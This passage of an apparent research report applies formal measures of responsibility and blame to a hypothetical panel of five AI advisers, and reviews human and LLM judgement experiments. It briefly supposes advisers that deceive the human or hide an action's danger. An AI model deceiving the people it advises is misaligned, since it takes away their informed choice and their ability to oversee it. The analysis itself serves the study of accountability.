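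The result about gaps also depends on having only two outcomes and no hidden information. Naumov and Tao give a procedure with a third option, "maybe", in which one agent can block any particular outcome but nobody can guarantee one. Hidden information matters because an agent may be able to prevent an outcome without knowing how. If Alice holds out two straws and Bob picks the short one, he could have picked the other, but he didn't know which was which. The definition of responsibility then has to require that the agent knew how to prevent the outcome, and with that change, elected dictatorship no longer exactly describes the procedures without gaps.

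### Responsibility for a gap

When each factory has 20 kilograms and A chooses first, A can't guarantee that the fish survive. But if A holds back, B can save them, so B will be responsible if they die. If A dumps, nobody is responsible for the dead fish. Jiang and Naumov call A second-order responsible in that case, because A could have prevented this gap in responsibility.

The idea extends to higher orders. Suppose a third factory, C, also has 20 kilograms and chooses last. If A dumps, nobody is first- or second-order responsible, but A is third-order responsible because it could have prevented the second-order gap. In a more familiar example from Jiang and Naumov, a conference paper goes unreviewed because nobody was assigned to it. The chair is second-order responsible, because the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer.

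They prove that n orders are enough to close every gap when n agents each act once in a fixed sequence, provided the harm was avoidable. Qi Shi's earlier result, for more general games, requires up to 2ⁿ − 1 orders, or 31 for five advisers.

The proof starts from any set of choices that would have avoided the harm. If the last agent alone departed from these choices, it could have prevented the harm and is responsible in the ordinary sense. If the last two agents departed from them, the second-to-last could have kept to its safe choice, and then either the harm would not have happened or the last agent would have been responsible. So if nobody is responsible in the ordinary sense, the second-to-last agent is second-order responsible. Each further step back through the agents adds at most one order.

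For the unanimous panel speaking in turn, the results are:

| Rule | Lowest order at which anybody is responsible | Who is responsible at that order |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 5 | Adviser 1 |
| q = 3 | 3 | Advisers 1, 2 and 3 |
| q = 5 | 1 | All five |

Jiang and Naumov present higher-order responsibility as a way to avoid the diffusion that comes with holding groups responsible. Under the majority rule, however, three advisers share it, and advisers 4 and 5 have none at any order even though they argued for the same harmful action. It is also hard to say what fifth-order responsibility should mean in practice. Adviser 1 helped cause a harm, so it seems strange to hold that adviser responsible only for the fourth in a series of gaps.

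If the advisers argue simultaneously under q = 1 or q = 3, the gap stays the same at every order, because no adviser can guarantee that anybody will be responsible.

Checking whether a procedure has gaps can be difficult when a logical formula describes it. For every harmful combination of choices, there must be an agent with an alternative that would have avoided the harm for every later choice by the others. This condition has three alternating layers of "for every" and "there is", and Jiang and Naumov prove that checking it is complete for the corresponding complexity class, Π₃. Checking for diffusion is only Π₂-complete, and so, surprisingly, is checking that a procedure has neither problem. Checking whether responsibility up to order d closes every gap is Π₂d₊₁-complete, so each extra order adds two more layers. With five advisers, the check is still easy because a computer can quickly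 go through all 32 combinations of arguments.

### Making several agents responsible on purpose

The papers on diffusion treat it as a defect because agents can blame one another or leave intervening to somebody else. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, which Naumov wrote with Sarah Mohsen, treats diffusion as a goal. A procedure in which agents take turns has "k-oversight" if, for every harmful outcome, at least k agents are responsible. With two-oversight, a single faulty or malicious agent can't cause harm unless another agent also fails to prevent it.

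One example has six factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump one load into one of the two lakes it is connected to, and the fish in a lake die only if all four factories connected to it dump there. One AI agent decides for the first three factories and another for the last three. Either agent can put one load in each lake, and the other can then add at most two loads to any lake. Each agent could therefore have saved all the fish on its own, so both are responsible if any die.

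Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any way of dividing up the decisions achieves k-oversight, k agents are enough. They rank each point in the procedure by roughly how many more mistakes would make the harm unavoidable. A single decision can lower this rank by at most one, and there is always an option that doesn't lower it. One agent makes every decision at rank 1, another every decision at rank 2, and so on up to k. The harm can happen only after the rank has dropped through all of these levels, so each of the k agents must have made a mistake it could have avoided.

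The same construction works for the majority panel. One adviser gives the human arguments until it argues for the action, then a second takes over until it does the same, and then a third. The human still hears up to five arguments and acts if three are in favour. Each of the three advisers can now stop the action by never arguing for it, so all three are responsible if it happens. No arrangement can guarantee more than three responsible advisers under this rule, because three mistakes are enough to cause the harm.

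There is also a fast algorithm that finds such an arrangement or shows that none exists. Its running time is polynomial in the size of a complete map of the procedure, which can be far larger than a formula describing the same procedure. The arrangement's drawback is that it gives each of the k agents a veto over the harmful action. If the panel can't tell beforehand which actions are harmful, those vetoes will block good actions too.

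### Responsibility without the power to prevent

*Peer Oversight* also describes three people who vote by paper ballot to kill a cat. None of them could have saved it alone, but the paper says that most people would still hold all three responsible. The definition in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) gives the same result. It requires that the agent chose autonomously, that its conduct was a cause of the outcome, and that it had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Causation is determined by the NESS test, so each argument on the unanimous panel is a cause.

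In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees require that the agent had an opportunity to avoid contributing to the outcome. The agent needs an alternative that is less likely to be a cause of the outcome, even if the outcome would happen anyway. Arguing against the action is never a cause of it, so all five advisers had such an alternative and are responsible under q = 1, q = 3 and q = 5. For the unanimous panel, this is a much better result than a responsibility gap.

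Gaps, which Braham and van Hees call "voids", can still occur under their definition. For example, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Neither is responsible for their failure to meet, because neither had an option with a better chance of avoiding it.

Philip Pettit argued that committees could produce responsibility voids too. Suppose three advisers vote on whether an action is legal, safe and useful, and the human acts if a majority says yes to each question. One adviser thinks the action is illegal, another thinks it is unsafe and the third thinks it is useless. All three oppose it, but each question gets two yes votes, so the human acts. According to Duijf and Van De Putte, Braham and van Hees deny that there is a void here if the advisers may vote untruthfully. Each adviser could have done more to stop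 the action by answering no to all three questions. It may be fair to expect that of politicians, but a designer who wants honest advice can hardly blame advisers for answering honestly.

Braham and van Hees prove that, in a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can avoid voids only by letting responsibility fragment, so that different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. Suppose a hiring committee is tied between Ben and Alice, both social choice theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Somebody who voted for Alice is responsible for hiring a social choice theorist but not for hiring a man, and the reverse is true of somebody who voted for Charlie. This isn't a problem on the five-adviser panel, where the only question is whether the human takes the action.

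### Responsibility for the risk of being decisive

*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (Heitzig and Hiller, 2020) also rejects the idea that an adviser can excuse itself by pointing to the others. Its games include both chance events with known probabilities and ambiguity, which is uncertainty to which nobody can justifiably attach a probability, and it treats other people's free choices as ambiguous. An adviser's responsibility therefore doesn't depend on how confident it is that its colleagues will support the action, and a voter's doesn't depend on opinion polls before the election.

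Heitzig and Hiller list properties that a measure of responsibility might be expected to have and test several measures against them. One is that if there is no uncertainty and a harm was avoidable, some agent or group must be at least partly responsible for it. Another is that everyone must have some way to avoid being responsible. The last column of the table gives the degree assigned to a single advocate on the majority panel.

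| What the measure adds up over an agent's choices | No voids? | Can everyone avoid responsibility? | One advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increases in the lowest possible probability of harm | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Increases in the worst-case probability of harm | No | Yes | 0 |
| Risk: the most a choice could have worsened the best result still achievable | Yes | No | 1 |
| Negligence: risk beyond the minimum the agent had to take | No | Yes | 1 |

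The measures of risk and negligence give each advocate a degree of 1 because the other four advisers might have split evenly, which would have made its argument decisive. The degree stays the same if all five advisers argue for the action, so recruiting allies doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility. It also stays the same if the advocate loses four to one and no harm occurs. This is reasonable for a measure of recklessness, but the degree cannot be used to identify who should answer for a harm that did happen.

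The two measures can give different results when there are more than two options. If the option with the most votes wins, a single adviser can't know which acceptable option it should support to defeat the harmful one. The risk measure then gives it a degree of 1 and the negligence measure gives it 0, whether or not it votes for the harmful option. Approval voting, which lets each adviser support any number of options, solves this problem. Under both measures, an adviser gets 0 if it supports everything except the harmful option and 1 if it supports only the harmful option. If the human instead follows one adviser chosen at random, each adviser that recommends the harmful option gets 1/5. Heitzig and Hiller conclude that no measure they tested is clearly the best.

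### Choosing a rule for an advisory panel

A designer can use the theorems about gaps and diffusion to work out who has the power to guarantee an outcome. If nobody on a majority panel is counterfactually responsible, no adviser had a veto. Someone may still be to blame, since Braham and van Hees would hold every advocate responsible for the same decision.

The theorems also don't show that one adviser should make the decision. Having a single decision-maker would make it clear whom to hold responsible, but one mistake by that adviser could then cause the harm, whereas on the majority panel three advisers would have to be mistaken. A designer may reasonably accept a responsibility gap to get this protection.

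The results also change if the human is free to reject the panel's advice. In an example from Naumov and Tao's paper on gaps, a university dean can either make a decision or delegate it to a committee of three. The dean alone is responsible for whatever the committee decides. Similarly, a human who always makes the final decision is the only one responsible for it, so there is no gap and no diffusion. This arrangement satisfies the theorems easily, but it can be unfair. If all five advisers deceive the human about the danger, the human is still counterfactually responsible, because the definition requires only that the human could have prevented the action, not that they knew it was harmful.

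A designer who instead chooses vetoes or peer oversight needs advisers that can fail separately, because five advisers are five agents in the theorems even if they share a language model and its flaws.

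## Whether the measures match human judgements

Many objections to the measures appeal to intuition. It seems wrong that an adviser can reduce its responsibility by recruiting allies, or that each vote counts as much in a 100–99 win as in a 1–0 win. Psychologists and economists have tested what people think about cases like these, mostly using small teams and votes about money. They call a critical contribution "pivotal".

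### Blame in losing teams

In the psychologists Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado's "triangle game", a participant and three imaginary teammates each estimated the number of triangles in a complicated figure. The participant then rated everyone's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) reports that Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility explained the ratings better than the everyday test did. Players got less credit or blame the more changes it would have taken to make them pivotal. But participants also blamed players more for larger errors, even when the size of the error didn't affect the result. If the team needed every estimate to be within two of the right answer, participants blamed a player who was off by four more than one who was off by three.

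People might have been splitting the blame equally among everyone who failed. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) designed a team for which this explanation and Chockler and Halpern's measure make different predictions. The team won only if C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did. Whether only B succeeds or only C does, three players fail, so an equal split gives A the same blame. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives A less blame when only B succeeds, because A is then further from being pivotal.

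The table shows how 61 psychology students in London rated A's blame for the team's loss. Zultan and colleagues didn't test the Shapley value, but one can calculate it by assuming that the players could have coordinated at no cost.

| Who succeeded | A's degree of responsibility | A's share under the Shapley value | Average blame for A (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 1/12 | 5.75 |
| B | 1/4 | 0 | 3.69 |
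| C | 1/2 | 1/6 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 1 | 1/2 | 6.95 |

Both measures put the four cases in the right order. However, C's success alone made no significant difference to A's blame, either here or in an earlier experiment with 83 education students in Jerusalem.

The Shapley value better matches how participants judged the players relative to one another. When everybody fails, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives all four players 1/3, while the Shapley value gives C and D 5/12 each and A and B only 1/12 each. Participants blamed C and D more than A and B. Zultan and colleagues explain this by counting the ways in which each player could have become pivotal. A is pivotal only if C and D both succeed, but C is pivotal if D and either A or B succeed.

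The case where only B succeeds is awkward for most definitions of causation. Because B succeeded, A's failure did not affect the team's result. The original Halpern-Pearl definition still counts A's failure as a cause of the loss, but its two later versions do not, and neither do NESS and CNESS, so a measure based on any of these four would give A 0. Participants gave A 3.69 out of 10. This might be evidence for the original definition, but players of the triangle game also blamed poor performance that had no effect on the result, and the same habit could explain the rating.

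### How important a contribution looked beforehand

If any one of ten bystanders could stop an attack and none of them helps, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. A lone bystander who did nothing would have the same degree, although people feel less responsible when others could also help. Lagnado and colleagues therefore suggest that judgements of responsibility combine how close a contribution was to being pivotal with how important it looked before anyone acted. They call this importance "criticality", but this report calls it "prior importance" to avoid confusion with Chockler and Halpern's term. A player's prior importance is 1 if the team cannot win without that player, and 1/m if any one of m players would be enough.

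An experiment with 40 people recruited online tested this idea. The rule for prior importance had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings of it. Their ratings of responsibility had a correlation of 0.77 with Chockler and Halpern's degree alone, 0.67 with prior importance alone, and 0.90 with a weighted combination of the two.

How close A was to being pivotal and how important A had looked each affected the ratings when the other stayed the same. In one team, A's average rating was 48 when A was two changes away from being pivotal, 58 when A was one change away, and at least 82 when A was already pivotal. In a comparison of two teams where A was two changes away in both, the average rating was 31 where A had looked less important and 54 where A had looked more important.

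The experiment gives stronger support for prior importance than for counting changes. Replacing Chockler and Halpern's degree with the everyday test lowered the combined correlation only from 0.90 to 0.89, because the two made very similar predictions for the teams in the experiment. However, prior importance may not be a separate factor. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023) argue in *Making a positive difference* that people's judgements of prior importance are closely linked to thinking about responsibility.

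The clearest conflict with Chockler and Halpern's measure came from teams in which all four players failed. If the team needed only one success to win, each player could have changed the result alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the team needed four successes, each player's degree is 1/4. But participants held player A more responsible when the team needed four successes than when it needed one.

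This result could reverse the order of the rules on the five-adviser panel. If the advisers' task is to prevent the harmful action, all five must argue against it under q = 1, like the team that needed four successes, while one objection is enough under q = 5. People who judged the panel as they judged the teams would then hold an advocate more responsible under q = 1 than under q = 5. If the task is instead to bring the action about, an advocate looks most important under q = 5.

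| Rule | Chockler and Halpern's degree | Prior importance for causing the action | Prior importance for preventing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |
| q = 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |

The teams in the experiment had an obvious goal, but an advisory panel doesn't have one, so the theory needs a way to choose between the last two columns.

Under the majority rule, the choice doesn't matter. Lagnado and colleagues also describe a version of prior importance that measures the proportion by which a player's failure would reduce the team's chance of winning. If each of the other four advisers is equally likely to argue for or against, the probability of the action is 11/16 if adviser 1 supports it and 5/16 if adviser 1 opposes it, a reduction of 6/11. The calculation for preventing the action gives the same fraction. This figure depends only on expectations, so it stays at 6/11 whether the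 panel turns out to be split or unanimous. Extra allies would therefore reduce only the other of the two components.

### Typical and atypical actions

Kirfel and Lagnado (2018), in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, studied how judgements change when somebody does something unusual. Their 453 participants watched an animated story about Tom and Ben, who both park in a market square on a Friday and stop a truck from making a delivery. In one version, the truck needs both parking spaces, so either car is enough to block it. In the other, the truck needs only one space, so both cars are needed to block it. Tom had parked there every day that week. Ben had either done the same or stayed away until Friday. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how far each man had caused the failed delivery.

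When both cars were needed for the blockage, participants gave Ben the higher rating if his parking was unusual. When either car was enough, they gave Tom the higher rating. Beckers argues that his own measure of responsibility predicts both patterns because it depends on what each agent could expect of the other. Suppose the probability of parking was expected to be 0.9 for Tom and 0.1 for Ben. If either car is enough, their degrees of responsibility match those of the reliable and unreliable assassins. If both cars are needed, Ben could expect his car to complete the blockage, while Tom could expect to block nothing.

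| Cars needed to block the truck | Tom's degree | Ben's degree | Tom's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9 + α | 0.1 + α | 6.66 | 6.16 |
| Two | 0.1 × (1 + α) | 0.9 × (1 + α) | 4.86 | 6.07 |

Here α is again Beckers's weight on causing the outcome.

The ratings in the bottom row come from participants who saw a sign warning drivers about the truck. Without the sign, the ratings for the two men did not differ significantly. This fits Beckers's measure, since drivers who knew nothing about the truck could not expect to block it. In *Causal judgments about atypical actions are influenced by agents' epistemic states* (2021), Kirfel and Lagnado report four further experiments on outcomes that need both agents. They conclude that people give a higher rating to the agent who acts unusually because that agent is better able to foresee the result.

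The evidence for the top row is weaker. Among participants who saw the sign, the difference between Tom and Ben was not quite significant (p = 0.063). Findings about outcomes that need only one contribution are also less well studied, according to *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*.

Participants gave higher ratings overall when either car was enough (6.52) than when it took both (5.27). Chockler and Halpern's measure predicts the opposite, with degrees of 1/2 and 1. The same problem arose with the losing teams. Beckers's measure gives the right order only if α is fairly large. If we average over the weeks when Ben parked often and those when he didn't, using the probabilities above, α must be greater than 4/3. Joining in an overdetermined harm would then be at least 57% as bad as causing one that depended on you. This is a rough estimate, because the probabilities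 are invented and the participants rated causation, not responsibility.

In a second experiment, with 735 participants, the truck could come on any day, on average once every nine days or once every four weeks. How often Ben parked no longer had a detectable effect on how people rated him relative to Tom. This may be because the differences in responsibility, by Beckers's measure, are much smaller here. If the truck has a one-in-nine chance of coming, every degree in the table shrinks to a ninth, and the gap of 0.8 in the top row becomes about 0.09.

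### Punishing the pivotal voter

Participants pay nothing to give a rating, so economists have also studied what people do when money is involved. *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014) describes an experiment in which three people voted in turn on how to divide money between themselves and recipients who had no vote. The recipients could then punish individual voters by reducing their payments. Recipients punished pivotal voters significantly more than the others.

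Suppose the first voter supports an unfair division, the second opposes it and the third supports it. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the first and third voters a degree of 1 each, so it doesn't single out the person who broke the tie. Baier and colleagues' strategic backward responsibility gives the third voter 2/3 and each of the others 1/6. This fits the extra punishment better, although it also assigns some responsibility to the voter who opposed the unfair division.

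The result may not be reliable. A thesis, *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, failed to replicate it and found that recipients punished voters according to how unkind their decisions were. If that is right, people may judge each adviser mainly by what it argued for, and no measure based on making a difference would explain the punishment.

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) studied how people behave when they are unlikely to be pivotal. They offered participants money for agreeing to the killing of a mouse. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if at least one member agreed. A significantly larger fraction agreed in the groups. In an earlier paper on this design, *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral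 Outcomes*, Falk and Szech report that the likelihood of choosing to kill varied steadily with how pivotal people felt.

The group's rule is the same as q = 1 on the panel, and it would increase the number of deaths even if nobody behaved differently. If three people in ten would agree when deciding alone, at least one member of a group of eight would agree about 94% of the time. The important result is therefore that a larger fraction of people agreed. This suggests that people treat not being pivotal as a reason to go ahead, but it doesn't show that they or anybody else would consider them less blameworthy afterwards.

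### How language models assign blame

When a group of agents fails, engineers may ask a language model for a quick judgement of responsibility. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about how responsible or blameworthy somebody was, with "no", "low", "medium" and "high" as the possible answers. Two psychology experts answered the questions independently, and the researchers kept only those on which the experts agreed. The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the experts' answer 58% of the time. For stories involving several people, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.627 with the experts' rankings.

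In one story, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader and the soldier who fires both know that workers are cleaning one of them, but the general doesn't. The platoon leader chooses that building, and the strike injures the workers. In the simplest causal model, any of the three could have prevented the injuries, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. But the general's degree of blame is 0 relative to his own beliefs.

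Yu and colleagues also looked for five factors inside five smaller models: intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, the ability to prevent the outcome, and obligation. Intention and obligation were the easiest to detect, and strengthening or weakening the models' internal representations of them changed the answers most consistently in the directions psychological theories predict. Chockler and Halpern's measures include neither factor. The five factors don't include the number of other contributors, so these tests don't show whether language models assign each ally less responsibility when there are more of them. The agreement of two experts is also a narrow standard for human judgement.

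### When a mismatch counts against a measure

An engineer using the degree of responsibility to find single points of failure can ignore most of these experiments, because a panel's redundancy doesn't depend on whom people blame.

The experiments matter more when somebody defends a measure by appealing to intuition. The triangle game supports Chockler and Halpern's intuition about the 11–0 and 6–5 elections, but the results for the losing teams and the blocked truck count against using the same formula to compare different decision rules. Someone who accepts that intuition as evidence can't dismiss these results just because they come from ordinary people.

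Matching people's judgements is neither necessary nor sufficient for a measure used to set penalties. People may resist a penalty that seems unfair, which is a reason to take their judgements seriously. But participants also blamed players for errors that had no effect on the result, and a court or regulator might reasonably want to punish bad conduct separately from assigning responsibility for the harm.

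Friedenberg and Halpern want their definition to describe how people use the word "blame", though they say it captures at best one such use. They also hope it will help with legal decisions and with designing machines that behave morally. These aims can conflict. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a score of 0 to anyone certain that the harm will happen anyway. This may describe how people in the mouse experiment excused themselves, but it would give a machine with the same certainty no reason to refuse the money.

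## Applying the measures to deliberation among AI agents

So far, the human has counted the advisers' arguments as simultaneous votes. Real advisers speak in some order and read one another's messages. They may all run on one language model, and the human they advise can ignore them. Each of these facts changes the causal model and often the scores. The panel figures in this section are this report's own calculations, applying the published definitions to new cases.

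### When the human stops reading

Suppose all five advisers submit arguments for the action and one argument is enough (q = 1). The human reads them in order and stops at the first convincing one. The model needs a new variable Pᵢ for each adviser, which is 1 if adviser i argues for the action and no earlier argument has persuaded the human. Here P₁ is 1 and P₂ to P₅ are 0. The human acts if any of the five is 1.

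This model has the same structure as the case of Suzy and Billy. Adviser 1's argument is a cause and the other four are not, even if all five are word-for-word identical. Under the original count, adviser 1's degree of responsibility is 1, because the action depends on its argument when P₂ to P₅ are held at their actual value of 0. The modified count includes those four variables and gives 1/5.

The table also covers a human who needs three arguments and stops after the third. The last three rows assume that each adviser was certain the others would argue for the action and that coordination would have been free.

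| Measure | q = 1: adviser 1 | q = 1: advisers 2–5 | q = 3: advisers 1–3 | q = 3: advisers 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility, original count | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility, modified count | 1/5 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Beckers's degree | α | 0 | α | 0 |
| Degree of blameworthiness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friedenberg and Halpern's division | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Under the modified count, reading in order clears the late speakers of responsibility but does not raise the early speakers' degrees. Under the original count, it also raises the early speakers' degrees to 1.

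A score of 0 for adviser 5 seems right if we want to know what influenced the human. But it is a poor measure of adviser 5's conduct, since adviser 5 differs from adviser 1 only in its place in the queue. The degree of blame partly corrects for this. If no adviser knew its place and all places were equally likely, each has a degree of blame of 1/5 under q = 1 and the original count, the same as when all the advisers speak at once. (The modified count gives only 1/25.) An operator who wants every adviser to have the same reason to be careful could therefore shuffle the arguments.

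Friedenberg and Halpern's division depends only on what groups could have prevented, so it gives adviser 5 a full share for an argument the human never read.

### When later advisers follow the first

If the human reads everything but advisers 2 to 5 repeat whatever adviser 1 says, adviser 1's argument is critical under every rule. The followers' scores are less predictable.

| Rule | Leader's degree of responsibility | Follower's, original count | Follower's, modified count | Leader's share (Shapley) | Follower's share (Shapley) |
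|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q = 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/5 | 1/10 |
| q = 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Adviser 2 becomes critical under the majority rule if we switch adviser 1, let adviser 5 follow it, and hold advisers 3 and 4 at their actual values. Only adviser 1's switch counts as a change, so adviser 2's degree is 1/2, compared with 1/3 when all five decided independently. The original count therefore makes adviser 2 more responsible for copying a conclusion than for reaching it independently, which is hard to defend. The modified count avoids this, but under q = 1 it assigns the followers no responsibility, as with the gang members who shot with their leader.

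Influence is seldom this complete. Suppose each of the other four would have followed adviser 1 into opposition with probability r, independently of the rest, and would otherwise have argued for the action anyway. Under the majority rule, adviser 1 can stop the action if at least two of them follow. Ignoring costs, its degree of blameworthiness is

1 − (1 − r)⁴ − 4r(1 − r)³,

which is 0.18 when r = 0.2 and 0.69 when r = 0.5. With no influence at all, an adviser that was certain about the others had a degree of 0. An adviser that speaks first to colleagues who might listen has much less of an excuse.

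Applying the measures would require an estimate of r, but a transcript in which five advisers agree looks the same whether or not four of them were following adviser 1. The obvious test is to replay the discussion many times with adviser 1 arguing against the action and count how often the others change their minds.

### Five copies of one model

If the advisers are copies of one model, a flaw in that model can have the same role as the persuasive first speaker. If the flaw is represented by its own variable, its degree of responsibility is 1 under every rule, like the speaker's. Under the majority rule, each copy still has a degree of 1/3 by the modified count. The original count gives each copy 1/2, for the same reason as with the followers.

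The developer who trained the model controls the flaw, and so, in a way, does the operator who chose to run it five times, but none of the advisers do. The operator could have used five different models instead, and the operator's blameworthiness depends on how much safer that would have been.

The evidence suggests that an operator who replaces four copies of a model with four other good models may get less variety than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed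 more. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar for forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data made little difference. The usual range for human forecasters is about 0.1 to 0.3.

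Suppose each model on the panel has a 10% chance of supporting a harmful action. Under the majority rule, five copies that always err together cause harm 10% of the time, while five independent models do so 0.9% of the time. Now suppose that five different models all make the same choice with probability c and otherwise err independently, so that the correlation between any two of them is c. With c = 0.77, the risk is 7.9%. Ignoring costs, the operator's degree of blameworthiness for using copies is 0.09 if the alternative was five independent models, but 0.02 if it was five models with this correlation. The figures for correlated models are rough, since the 0.77 comes from forecasts and not from yes-or-no recommendations.

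Correlated errors can also have a common cause other than shared training. If a falsified safety report misled all five advisers, the report is the critical variable, and it might have misled a different set of models too.

One could go further and merge the five copies into a single variable, which would have a degree of 1. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, give a causal account of when to treat a group as one agent: roughly, when describing the group as rationally pursuing a goal successfully predicts what it does. They start from a causal game, a causal model with added decisions and utilities, and look for a simpler model that has a single decision-maker and faithfully captures the detailed one.

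Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is a learning system with two parts. An actor chooses actions that a critic will rate highly, and the critic tries to predict the true reward. Neither part maximises the reward, yet the pair behaves as though it did. Under their definition, anything can count as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with the circumstances.

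By this standard, five copies that recommend every action regardless of the facts would not form a non-trivial agent. The panel would have to change its recommendations when the stakes changed, as we would expect if it had a single goal. Even then, the account only justifies describing the panel as an agent and doesn't show that it can deserve blame. If the copies belong to different people, a degree of 1 for the whole panel still has to be divided by some other rule.

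### A human who can refuse

To give the human a choice, let R be 1 if the human is willing to follow the panel's recommendation and 0 otherwise. Under the majority rule, the human acts only if R = 1 and at least three advisers argue for the action. Setting R to 0 stops the action, so the human's willingness has a degree of responsibility of 1. Each adviser's argument still becomes critical after two colleagues switch, so its degree stays at 1/3. The human's free choice therefore does not reduce the advisers' responsibility in Chockler and Halpern's sense.

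The measures based on beliefs do fall if the advisers were unsure whether the human would listen. The table assumes they put the probability of this at one half.

| Measure (q = 3) | Human as a fixed rule | Human free to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Degree of blame (others at 0.9) | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Degree of blameworthiness (others at 0.9) | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| Beckers's degree (others certain) | α | α/2 |

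Friedenberg and Halpern's division changes even if everyone was sure the human would agree, because the human becomes a sixth member of the group and could have stopped the action alone. Under the majority rule, the human's share is 1/2 and each adviser's share drops from 1/5 to 1/10. Under q = 1, each adviser's share is 1/30, since all five would have had to hold back to stop the action. Under q = 5, all six get 1/6. Adding the human again dilutes the advisers' blame, so a company could cut their share by hiring somebody to approve every recommendation.

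Under the counterfactual definition that Naumov and his co-authors use, who is responsible depends on whether the human may also act without a recommendation. If the human may not, each adviser under q = 5 keeps its veto and remains responsible. If the human may, only the human is responsible, like the dean who delegates a decision.

Some humans ask for advice after deciding to act. If such a human would have acted anyway, stopping the action requires changing their prior intention as well as three of the five arguments. The intention and each argument then have a degree of 1/4. The advisers' degrees fall, but not to 0, even though their advice made no difference.

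Hart and Honoré treated only the man with the oil as a cause of the forest fire, so on their view an informed decision by the human might clear the advisers of responsibility entirely. That is harder to accept if the advisers hid the danger, because then the human didn't knowingly choose the harm.

### Silence, opposition and removal

The calculations so far have assumed that an adviser's alternative was to argue against the action. It could also have stayed silent, or an engineer could have removed it from the panel. When the human needs three arguments in favour, all three changes have the same effect because each removes one argument in favour. Under other rules, their effects differ. The table gives each adviser's degree of responsibility when all five argue for the action and the same kind of change is available to every adviser.

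| What an adviser does instead | Human acts if more argue for than against | Human acts if everyone on the panel argues for |
|---|---|---|
| Argues against | 1/3 | 1 |
| Keeps quiet | 1/5 | 1 |
| Leaves the panel | 1/5 | 1/5 |

In the middle column, if two colleagues change sides, the count becomes 3–2 and adviser 1 can change the outcome. If advisers can only fall silent, four colleagues have to do so before adviser 1's argument matters. In the last column, one objection blocks the action, but removing an adviser leaves a smaller panel that is still unanimous. An engineer who tested that panel by removing one adviser at a time would therefore find that no adviser matters, even though each had a veto.

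The natural way to judge an adviser's conduct is to compare what it said with what it should have said. For an engineer, it is more useful to compare the current system with one they could actually switch to, such as the same system with the adviser removed or running on a different model.

### Attribution scores in working systems

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, measured how much this choice matters in real teams of language models. They ran teams of four to six agents on benchmarks for planning, office work, web research and programming, with GPT-5.4 behind every agent in the main experiments. An agent's score is the average effect of changing that agent, and the researcher has to choose the change, the groups of other agents to average over, and the result to measure. The Shapley value is one such average. Another is leave-one-out, the everyday test, which changes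 one agent and keeps the others as they were.

They compared four kinds of change: removing the agent and running the team without it, using a language model to simulate the removal (which takes much less computation), replacing the agent's underlying model with a weaker one, and improving the agent's prompt.

Having the judge imagine the removal didn't work well. On the planning benchmark, a game based on Minecraft, the judge's prediction disagreed with the real run in 30–52% of cases, mostly because it predicted that the smaller team would succeed when it failed. GPT-5.4 was no better at this than GPT-5-mini. This suggests that asking a chatbot what would have happened is an unreliable way to fill in a causal model of a panel.

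How evenly importance is spread across agents also depends on the kind of change. Lu and colleagues measured this with an entropy score that is lower when a few agents get most of the credit and reaches 1 when all agents get equal amounts. In teams with a central coordinator, the score was 0.58 when agents were actually removed and 0.93 when their models were replaced. Removing the coordinator can stop the team from working, but a coordinator with a weaker model can still pass messages on. Removal tests how much the team needs an agent, while replacement tests how much it needs that agent's model, so neither score reflects the coordinator's true importance.

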